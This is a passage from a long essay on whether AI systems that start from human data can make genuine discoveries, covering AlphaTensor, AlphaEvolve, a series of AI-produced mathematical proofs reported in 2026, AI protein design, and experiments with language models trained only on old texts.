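AlphaTensor is such a learner for matrix multiplication. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for a multiplication method into a single-player game. The game starts with a three-dimensional grid of numbers representing the whole multiplication task. Each move subtracts a simple pattern that corresponds to one multiplication, and the player wins by reducing every number to zero. The player loses one point per move, so the highest-scoring game gives the method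 with the fewest multiplications.

There are usually more than 10¹² possible moves, which creates a severe cold-start problem. Fawzi and colleagues solved this without human examples. Clearing a given grid is hard, so they made grids by adding random patterns together, which is easy and gives a known way to clear each one. AlphaTensor learned by imitating these artificial solutions while also practising on the real task, which worked much better than doing either alone.

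AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply two 4×4 matrices to 47 in an arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it found a way to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix with 76 multiplications instead of 80. It also found more than 14,000 essentially different ways to multiply 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications, where mathematicians had known only Strassen's. This variety fits Silver and Sutton's view that a system without human examples can explore more widely.

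AlphaEvolve later found the 48-multiplication method that AlphaTensor had not found, which counts against the idea that starting from human data must lead to a weaker result. But AlphaTensor built its solutions from a small set of whole numbers, such as those from −2 to 2, so it could not have found AlphaEvolve's complex-valued method. The systems also came three years apart and used different search techniques.

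The difference in generality is clearer. AlphaTensor's developers designed its game and its network for one kind of problem. AlphaEvolve's models could already write programs, so its developers could apply it to dozens of mathematical problems and to Google's computer systems by supplying a starting program and a verifier for each.

### The parallel with evolution

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a loop that mimics natural selection. The language model supplies variation by changing successful programs, and the verifier determines which versions survive. This matches Sutton's account of discovery, in which a language model by itself supplies only the variation.

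Karpathy compared pretraining as a whole to evolution, whereas in AlphaEvolve the pretrained model supplies mutations within a separate evolutionary process. Biological mutations are random with respect to what an organism needs, but the model's changes are better than random because it has learned from human programmers. It can also combine ideas from several programs in one edit.

The process is also partly cultural, because the search builds each new program by copying and modifying earlier ones, much as contestants do in online programming competitions. The model also inherits human preferences. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that FunSearch tended to find symmetric solutions, partly because these need less code and partly because the model had learned from code written by people. That tendency helped with cap sets, but TTT-Discover's record solution to the Erdős problem is asymmetric,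 unlike AlphaEvolve's. A search can therefore reach solutions that people might not favour, provided the verifier rewards them.

### The need for a cheap and reliable verifier

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best when a computer can score solutions quickly and the score reflects small improvements. It is poorly suited to finding proofs because an incomplete proof usually gets no score. AlphaProof can still search for proofs because it learns to estimate how many steps remain and trains on easier variants of the problem.

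AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to test one solution, but Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments. A TTT-Discover run makes 25,600 attempts. If each attempt needed a one-day laboratory experiment, running them one at a time would take about 70 years.

Checking can take a lot of computation in mathematics too. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes a search for networks with a special property that are very hard to find and verify. Earlier computer searches had found examples with up to 10 nodes, and AlphaEvolve found examples with up to 163.

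A verifier also has to measure what people want. The organizers of the processor competition confirmed that TTT-Discover's program met the rules, but warned that its use of less precise numbers could cause errors in larger applications. The verifier had tested only for the precision the rules required. Although AlphaEvolve's search is automatic, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using it spent many months learning from its failures which constraints they had not stated and which scores led to valid solutions.

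## The mathematical proofs of 2026

Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that new theorems lie outside what people currently understand, so existing human data cannot contain them. This is true by definition, but systems built on language models pretrained on human data still proved hundreds of new theorems in 2026.

In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit-distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's estimate of how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 1 August the company released ten more results, including a proof that there are non-sofic groups, infinite systems of symmetries that finite ones cannot approximate. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. The model generated the arguments, people used it to write them up as papers, and it then translated the arguments into Lean.

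### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that it can. In the solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up while its energy stays finite.

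OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the system worked. The company ran groups of agents, copies of an unreleased model that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving the unforced version of an easier problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used the company's coding agent to pass the most useful findings between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

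The agents also had a human strategy to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one with a singularity. Their construction did not meet the conditions of the prize because it needed a force that was not smooth, so the missing step was to find a smooth one.

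Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just taken that step for the Euler equations, also with AI. On the day of the announcements, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained the strategy. He wrote that each new layer is a small, rapidly varying correction, which the existing flow amplifies until the correction dominates, just in time for the next layer.

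On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that a singularity can form in the Navier–Stokes equations without any outside force. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof follows a route experts had expected to work. It uses a computer to find an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies nearby.

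### The release of 6 October

OpenAI released its largest set of results on 6 October. Quanta Magazine counted 377, while *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372, out of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. The paper reports that OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 as full solutions and 27% as solutions of special cases, and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to the same internal model as the Navier–Stokes announcement did.

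One of the results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many prime numbers there are up to n. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error is never much larger than √n. The error depends on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are the inputs that make the function equal zero. The hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter lie on one vertical line, called the critical line.

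OpenAI's model proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that no such zero is more than 3/8 away from the line. This limits the error to roughly n^(7/8). For primes up to 10¹⁰⁰, of which there are about 4 × 10⁹⁷, the error is at most around 3 × 10⁸⁷, compared with 10⁵⁰ under the full hypothesis.

The model also proved the Unique Games Conjecture. In a unique game, a solver gives each variable one of k values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture says that, for large enough k, it is NP-hard to tell games in which nearly all the constraints can hold at once from games in which hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The proof implies that, for many practical optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better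 approximation than the standard one.

A third result, L = BPL, is that random choices add no real power to programs with very little memory. If such a program can reliably answer a yes-or-no question using random choices, another can answer it without them and with about as little memory.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and later results

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the assumption that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Computer scientists had used it to argue that many other problems are hard.

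OpenAI released a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, with a Lean proof, on 26 October. Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The algorithm's number of steps still grows faster than any fixed power of n, so whether P equals NP remains open. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

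In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, obtained by running its own research software on an internal Claude model. The conjecture implies that quantum computers have no enormous advantage in answering yes-or-no questions about random data. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that human experts have already understood the proof and explained it clearly in writing. He thinks people would very likely have proved it themselves given some more years.

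On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The result concerns two formulas for combining the numbers in a grid. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large grid with relatively few additions and multiplications, but the proofs show that the number of these operations needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

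### The Riemann hypothesis

In August, Anthropic asked Claude to work on the full Riemann hypothesis. The model did not prove it, but raised the proven lower bound on the share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic presented the result as an example of AI extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas, and did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

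On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of a generalization to related functions. He had found the proof with Claude, and it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the right statement and that several independently written checkers accept it.

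*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's announcement, which describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge set out to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem and identified the setting in which they might carry over. Claude then supplied much of what followed and, by Alpöge's account, far outpaced him near the end.

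He calls the proof a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis for a different number system. That version concerns the number of solutions to an equation. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, counting repetitions, so if a polynomial of degree 100 has a tenfold zero at each solution, there are at most ten solutions.

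It is hard to find something that behaves like a repeated zero for ordinary whole numbers. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and a whole number has no obvious derivative. The new proof instead uses a chain of theta lifts, an established tool for turning one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which is 1,000 links when X is a million. Alpöge singled out this suggestion as the one that would astonish other mathematicians.

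Human guidance mattered more here than in the October results. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that the proof, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that no current AI could have found the proof alone. He may be right, but the work also drew on a method that OpenAI's model had produced without such guidance. Alpöge's timeline begins with an OpenAI announcement of 6 October about a Stepanov-style determinant.

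### The case for synthesis

Number theorists have studied the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis more closely than most of the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that it connects existing concepts in unsuspected ways. Number theorists had long expected any such proof to need new ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

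Several other proofs also built on existing human mathematics. The Navier–Stokes proof extended Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy. The mathematician Timothy Gowers said that OpenAI's model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" to disprove the unit-distance conjecture, though he thought no person should get credit for the solution itself. Tao's first impression was that the Riemann proof draws on the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to the study of symmetry.

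The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP also end with an old technique. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says that both appear to compress a calculation in a very elaborate way and then use diagonalization, which constructs an object that differs from every item on a list. Neither uses geometric complexity theory, a research program that mathematicians had developed for this kind of question. The models inherited human techniques here, but not the experts' view of which approach to take.

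A synthesis can be hard to find even when every part is familiar. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five techniques from a list of 1,000, and a proof also has to apply them in the right order to the right objects. Few people know two distant fields well enough to notice that a tool from one solves a problem in the other. Language models are trained on text about both, so pretraining may be especially good preparation for such discoveries.

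### The case for new constructions

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, by contrast, seems to use a new kind of code. Proofs in this area usually encode a value as a very long string and check the string by reading only a few positions. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, read the paper the night it was released. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces messages in which she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She described the construction as recursive and unlike the two codes specialists already used, the long code and the short code.

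Another of the October results lowers the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices from about n^2.37 to n^2.25, so doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. Aaronson says it uses a completely different approach from the earlier records. Claude's use of theta lifts in place of repeated zeros may also count as a new idea, although the lifts themselves are old.

Moshkovitz's verdict was a first impression of a paper she found almost impossible to read without AI help. She also suspects that a more natural proof may exist, using a code that people already know. Computer scientists have long built codes with noise tests, so the model's code is a new example of a human concept, which is less of a departure than inventing the concept of a code.

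Experts had longer to examine the quasi-Riemann proof, and people can mistake a known idea for a new one when an author presents it badly. The written papers can also be unreliable. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen have shown that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match its written proof. A mathematician who reads only the paper may therefore be judging a different argument from the one the computer checked.

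The novelty of the Riemann proof will take longer to judge. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version would fill about 60,000 pages. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude rewrote the Lean code in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide in ordinary mathematical language, but relies on 13 statements it does not prove. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas.

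A more practical test of a new concept is whether it helps with other problems. By August, OpenAI could list five papers by other researchers that followed from the unit-distance result, including a disproof of another well-known conjecture for real numbers. That suggests the model found a reusable idea, though it used existing mathematics to find it.

### What the two readings imply for the ceiling

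Both readings contradict the strong version of the ceiling claim, because nobody knew these theorems were true before the systems proved them. The readings differ on whether there might be a higher ceiling.

If the systems can only combine human ideas, they should eventually fail at problems that require a new concept. But they could solve many more problems before reaching that limit, because people have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Experts also cannot say in advance which problems require a new concept, and they wrongly believed that the quasi-Riemann hypothesis did.

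If Moshkovitz is right about the Unique Games proof, a system that starts from human data can also invent mathematical objects that people have not thought of, which would be much stronger evidence against a ceiling. Someone who believes in the ceiling could still reply that defining a new code for an existing purpose is easier than finding a new way to see a whole field, as Riemann did when he connected prime numbers to the zeros of a function. None of the experts quoted here credits an AI system with a change on that scale, though they have not yet had time to digest most of the proofs.

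More than 3,600 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI's model tried yielded no published result in October. These problems do not necessarily mark the limit of what human concepts can do. The average successful attempt used only a few hours of computing, so the model may have failed on many of the others for lack of time. Aaronson assumed OpenAI had tried the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and was surprised that it was missing from the October release. Another system's proof of the conjecture appeared a month later.

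The proofs weaken Silver and Sutton's argument about inherited concepts, at least for mathematics. Aaronson says most experts expected the opposite of one of OpenAI's October results, which was about using a classical source of information to carry out any quantum operation. Two companies' models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in the research literature. Whatever the models learned about expert opinion in pretraining, they still found arguments against it.

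The proofs provide little evidence about the weaker version of the ceiling claim, since there is again no comparable system trained without human data. Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs of VP ≠ VNP may be similar because shared human data leads different models to the same ideas, or because one route to a proof is much easier to find than the others.

The proofs are also consistent with Silver and Sutton's main thesis, that imitation alone is not enough. OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes work gives the date the model's training began but not the training method, and it does not compare the finished model with its base model. It is therefore unclear how much pretraining and RL each contributed to the proofs. The agents could also read the stored copy of the internet while they worked, so human writing contributed directly to the search as well as through the model's weights.

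### Sutton's exception for mathematics

Sutton had already made an exception for mathematics in his interview with Patel. He compared it to planning, in which a system calculates the consequences of its possible actions, whereas in the physical world it must learn them from observation.

On this view, proving a theorem resembles playing Go, where a system with enough computing power can work out what follows from the rules without any observations. The proofs of 2026 are therefore compatible with Sutton's doubts about language models in the physical world. But they count against citing new theorems as an example of what systems that begin with human data cannot produce.

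The Navier–Stokes result illustrates his distinction. The proof shows what follows from the equations, which treat a fluid as perfectly continuous. Real water consists of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast, so it will not behave as the solution does near the singularity. People had to learn from experiments that water is made of molecules, because they could not have worked it out from the equations alone.

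However, the systems had to do more than the word "planning" suggests. A planner in Go chooses among at most a few hundred moves, but a mathematician can define any object and try to prove any intermediate statement about it. In OpenAI's accounts of the August results and the Navier–Stokes proof, the argument was translated into Lean after the system had found it. Lean verified the argument, but apparently did not guide the search as the verifiers in FunSearch and AlphaProof did. The models had to judge which unfinished ideas were promising. They may have learned this from human mathematics, from RL or from both.

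### Protein design

Protein design is a better test of Sutton's claim about the physical world. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and many drugs work by binding to a protein in the body. To design a protein that binds a chosen target, a researcher has to predict how the molecules will behave, and only a laboratory experiment can confirm the prediction, not a proof that a computer can check.

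*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 24 November 2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose models can design proteins that bind to chosen targets by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding across five targets. UA.News reported that about 11% of the designs bound (*OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, 2026). A random chain of amino acids would almost never bind to a chosen target. If every design had an independent 11% chance of binding, whatever its target, a laboratory that tested 20 designs would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that bound (1 − 0.89²⁰).

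A model trained largely on text can therefore make useful predictions about physical objects that did not exist when people wrote the text. This is evidence against a sharp division between knowing what people say and knowing what will happen. But specialized biology models helped supply the amino-acid sequences and choose which candidates to test. Those models learn from measured data about proteins, so the result does not isolate what GPT-6.2 learned from human writing.

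The success rate also doesn't measure what Sutton is asking for. The 11% binding rate reflects the knowledge the model had when it made the designs. To show that it can learn an empirical world, researchers would have to give it the results of the failed 89% and test whether its next designs bind more often.

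## Tests with models trained only on old texts

Silver and Sutton claim that a system inherits the errors in the thinking it learns from. A researcher can test this in physics by training a model only on text written before a known discovery, then asking it to make that discovery. If the model succeeded, that would show that the older concepts had not limited it to what people believed at the time.

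### The relativity test

In his essay on the Sutton interview, Patel guessed that a language model trained on all the text up to 1900 probably could not come up with relativity from scratch. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, speaking at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, proposed stopping the training text at 1911 and seeing whether the model could find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

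The cutoff date greatly changes the task. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the equivalence principle, which holds that a person in a small closed lift cannot tell gravity from acceleration. He had also used the principle to predict that the Sun bends starlight, though by only half the right amount. A model trained on texts up to 1911 would have these premises and need to develop them into a full theory, which requires giving up flat space. A model trained on texts up to 1900 would first have to question whether all observers agree on which events happen at the same time, an assumption very few authors had challenged. Patel's version therefore tests inherited concepts more directly.

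### Wolf's good students

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a related argument in *The Einstein AI model* (2025). He recalls that he got top marks at school because he could predict what the examiners would ask, but became a mediocre researcher because he found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks language models are good students of the same kind. Developers test them on hard questions with known answers, whereas Copernicus and Einstein made their discoveries by rejecting accepted ideas. He expects current methods to produce models that go along with such ideas instead of questioning them.

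Part of Wolf's argument is out of date. He wrote that language models had not created any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, but the proofs of 2026 did that. He also predicted that a model would soon find a proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians, and said that this would not count. He treats move 37, AlphaGo's celebrated move against Lee Sedol, in the same way. In his view, it was an excellent answer to a question already contained in the rules of Go, while the equivalent of Einstein's achievement would be to invent Go. He repeated the comparison in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

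By that standard, the proofs do not refute Wolf's argument, since people chose the problems. It is less clear that pretraining is to blame. The training text includes Copernicus and Einstein as well as the textbooks they contradicted, so a base model has been trained on many examples of dissent. Wolf says that obedience suits developers who want helpful assistants, and he asks them to find a way to reward models for questioning what they know. He is criticizing the reward, as Silver and Sutton do when they object to human raters.

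Wolf suggested testing a model on a recent discovery that should not be in its training data. With models trained only on old texts, researchers can run the same test using discoveries whose importance is already clear.

### Machina Mirabilis

In March 2026 Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried a version of the test in a project called Machina Mirabilis, after Einstein's "miracle year" of 1905. The science writer Philip Ball discussed it in a *Nature* feature that September. *Nature：AI重生到1900，这一世抢先爱因斯坦提出光量子* (网易, 2026) reports that Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion weights, from scratch on about 22 billion tokens of books and newspapers from before 1900. He deleted every document that mentioned Einstein, relativity or quantum mechanics, and filtered out modern prefaces and footnotes. He also assembled about 290 million tokens from more than 2,600 historical works on physics.

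One question concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The prompt included the observation that light below a certain frequency frees no electrons, however bright it is. Above that frequency, brighter light frees more electrons, and higher-frequency light gives each one more energy. The prompt also included the classical assumptions, so that the model could look for the faulty one.

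Einstein's solution was that light delivers its energy in separate portions, each proportional to the frequency:

K = hf − φ

K is the most energy an electron can have as it leaves the metal, f is the light's frequency, h is Planck's constant, and φ is the energy the electron needs to escape. If φ is 2.3 electronvolts, a photon of red light with 1.8 electronvolts frees no electrons, while a photon of violet light with 3.1 electronvolts frees an electron with up to 0.8 electronvolts of energy left.

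In one answer, GPT-1900 suggested that light might consist of many separate parts with different frequencies. Hla called this a flash of intuition but said that the model was far from rediscovering the light quantum. The suggestion lacks the link between frequency and energy that explains the threshold. It may also not have been new to the model, because the physics texts included Newton's *Opticks*, in which Newton suggested that light consists of small bodies.

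GPT-1900 failed most of the other physics tasks. 张 reports that Hla also gave it the lift thought experiment, and that it mostly imitated the language of old physics without showing an understanding of how the phenomena were related.

The training Hla did after pretraining makes even the partial success hard to interpret. Two modern models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3 Haiku, helped write the questions and answers used to train GPT-1900 to follow instructions, and modern models scored its answers during RL. A scoring model trained on modern physics could give higher marks to answers that move towards the idea of light quanta. RL would then teach GPT-1900 some modern physics even if all its pretraining text was old. Hla acknowledged in the project's log that using modern models had weakened the claim that GPT-1900 was free of later knowledge.

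He trained a second model, *GPT-1905*, on about 40 billion tokens of text from before 1905. This text covers Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, two of Einstein's starting points, but not special relativity or the photon. That makes GPT-1905 better suited to the test than GPT-1900, although it is no larger.

### talkie

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a much larger model, with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Its training texts are too recent for the relativity test. Levine and colleagues instead suggest asking such models to come up with later inventions, such as the photocopying process patented in 1942 or Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines. So far they have reported two simpler experiments.

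In the first test, they measured talkie's cross-entropy loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The loss is measured in bits per byte of text, and it is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability. A byte is roughly one letter, so an increase of 0.2 makes a description of 100 letters about a million times less probable (2²⁰). Average loss increased for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

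The increase in surprise may not be caused by the training cut-off. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model trained on classical Chinese texts up to 1840 and tests it on histories compiled later. Surprise rose for later years, but it also rose in other models of old text without that cut-off, including one whose training collection contained the test work. Later events may involve words and subjects that are rarer in old writing. It is also much easier for a model to find a discovery unsurprising when someone describes it than to propose it.

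The second experiment comes closer to testing discovery. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on old text a few example programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked them to write new ones. Each model had 100 attempts per problem. For comparison, they trained models of the same design on modern web pages, which include a lot of code.

The models trained on old text did far worse but improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing one plus sign in the original to a minus sign.

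Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It could also be luck, because a model that copies an example with small random changes will sometimes make the right change in 100 attempts. If the understanding is real, the model applied an idea from old mathematics in a setting that did not exist when people wrote its training text. That would be a small step beyond the text, and it depended on present-day examples.

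### Leaks of later knowledge

A single modern footnote in the training text can reveal an answer, and old documents are often misdated. talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, list his laws, and give some facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues found that the most accurate modern programs for reading scanned pages, which are AI models, also tend to insert modern facts.

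talkie's later training began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias from the period, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge and conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After RL, an earlier version of talkie answered in the numbered lists of a modern website.

Researchers can look for leaks by asking a model about events after its cut-off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which presents the model TypewriterLM, does this with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about a late event suggests a leak. But the paper used a modern model to choose the events, so the test favours events that modern models can recall, and it could easily miss a leak about an obscure physics paper.

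*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1900, though simpler than training one on old texts, does not work reliably, especially when the later knowledge is related to the question only through cause and effect. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead restate known discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms and ask models to reconstruct the solutions. This allows researchers to use the strongest models, but a model may still recognize a problem despite the new wording.

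### Small models and missing physics

The models trained on old text are very small by current standards. The table compares their pretraining compute with that of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model, assuming six operations per weight per token. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a collection of old Polish texts, gives the figures for Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM.

| Model | Text ends | Weights (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Share of Llama 3's computation |
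|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | before 1900 | 3.3 | 22 | 1/14,000 |
| GPT-1905 | before 1905 | 3.3 | 40 | 1/8,000 |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on version | 4 | 80 | 1/3,300 |
| TypewriterLM | before 1913 | 7.2 | 54 | 1/2,700 |
| talkie | end of 1930 | 13 | 260 | 1/310 |

The text is also of poor quality. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, models trained on old pages read by conventional scanning software performed only 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Language is also a problem for the relativity test, because Hla's models learned from English, while Einstein and Planck published mainly in German. Much of the relevant physics may therefore be missing or present only in summaries.

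Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026. They estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie, which has 13 billion weights, among the largest models of its kind. A trillion tokens is about a fifteenth of Llama 3's training data, and even less text is available from before 1900. There may never be enough old text to pretrain a model comparable to those that proved theorems in 2026, although RL could make up some of the difference.

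### Hints and experiments

Hla chose the puzzling observations and set them next to the assumptions they contradicted, whereas Einstein had to decide which of many puzzles were worth pursuing. The lift is a larger hint because it illustrates the equivalence principle, on which Einstein built general relativity.

Hindsight also helps people choose among the model's answers. A reader who knows about light quanta will notice a sentence about separate pulses among many failed answers, but a physicist in 1900 would have had no reason to pick it out. NetEase (网易) reports that Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks producing a statement resembling relativity may not be the hardest part.

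A model that only reads cannot check its ideas, and Silver and Sutton say this ability is what's missing. Philipp Lenard reported that brighter light does not give the electrons more energy only in 1902, after GPT-1900's texts were written, so the prompt had to supply this photoelectric evidence, which the model could not find out for itself. A fairer test would let the model ask for any experiment that was possible at the time and have people report the result, even if it was unhelpful. That would test the disputed combination of pretraining followed by experience.

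General relativity depends less on new experiments than quantum theory does, so Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses it as his main case in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He argues that AI has mastered induction, which finds patterns in data, and is quickly mastering deduction, which works out what follows from premises. He thinks it lacks a mechanism for abduction, which invents an explanation for something puzzling.

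Zahavy's target is the theory that creativity is a form of data compression. On that theory, a scientist prefers the explanation T of the data D that makes this total smallest:

length(T) + length(D given T)

Newton's theory could not explain about 43 arcseconds per century of the shift in Mercury's orbit. Writing down that two-digit discrepancy takes about 7 bits, far fewer than stating general relativity. Compressing that observation would therefore have given nobody a reason to replace Newton's theory.

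Einstein had another reason, however. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. A system good at deduction could find that contradiction in the texts of 1911 without new data. It would still have to choose which theory to change and invent the replacement, so the contradiction only partly closes the gap that Zahavy describes.

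Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked with Vafa on the planetary orbits experiment, also doubts that current models can infer a general law from sparse data. But 张 reports that Mullainathan considers the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture a real conceptual advance, because the model introduced some small new abstractions. He thinks an AI scientist would need to combine existing human knowledge, data from the real world and skill with mathematical objects.

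### Results that would count for or against a ceiling

If a model trained on old texts free of later material arrived at special relativity without a modern scorer or leading hints, that would be strong evidence that inherited concepts are not an absolute barrier in physics, just as they were not in mathematics.

A failure is much weaker evidence than a success. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that old concepts would stop any model from finding relativity. If a small model would have only a 1% chance of success without that barrier, its failure raises the estimate to just 50.3%. If a far more capable model would have a 50% chance, its failure raises the estimate to 67%. Hla's results are close to the first case. Nearly all the physicists of 1905 also failed to find relativity, even though they could do experiments.

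Levine and colleagues used matched modern models, which suggests a useful control. Researchers could ask a modern model of the same size to explain the photoelectric effect and apply the explanation to new cases. If it failed too, despite having read the answer, researchers could infer little about old concepts from the old model's failure. Training larger models on the same old texts would also help. Steady improvement with size would suggest that the smaller models lacked ability, while the ceiling claim predicts a plateau at the physics of the period.

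Testing the weaker version of the claim requires comparing different starting points. No one can yet train a physicist from random weights, but researchers could remove a single concept from the training text. Most physicists in 1900 believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether. Researchers could train two models on the same library, but for one of them replace the works on the ether with an equal amount of unrelated text. They would then give both models the same experimental results. If the model without the ether found relativity more often, the inherited concept would have hindered the other model. The opposite result is also plausible, because Lorentz derived much of the mathematics of special relativity while trying to explain how bodies move through the ether.

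## What the dispute implies about the danger of AI

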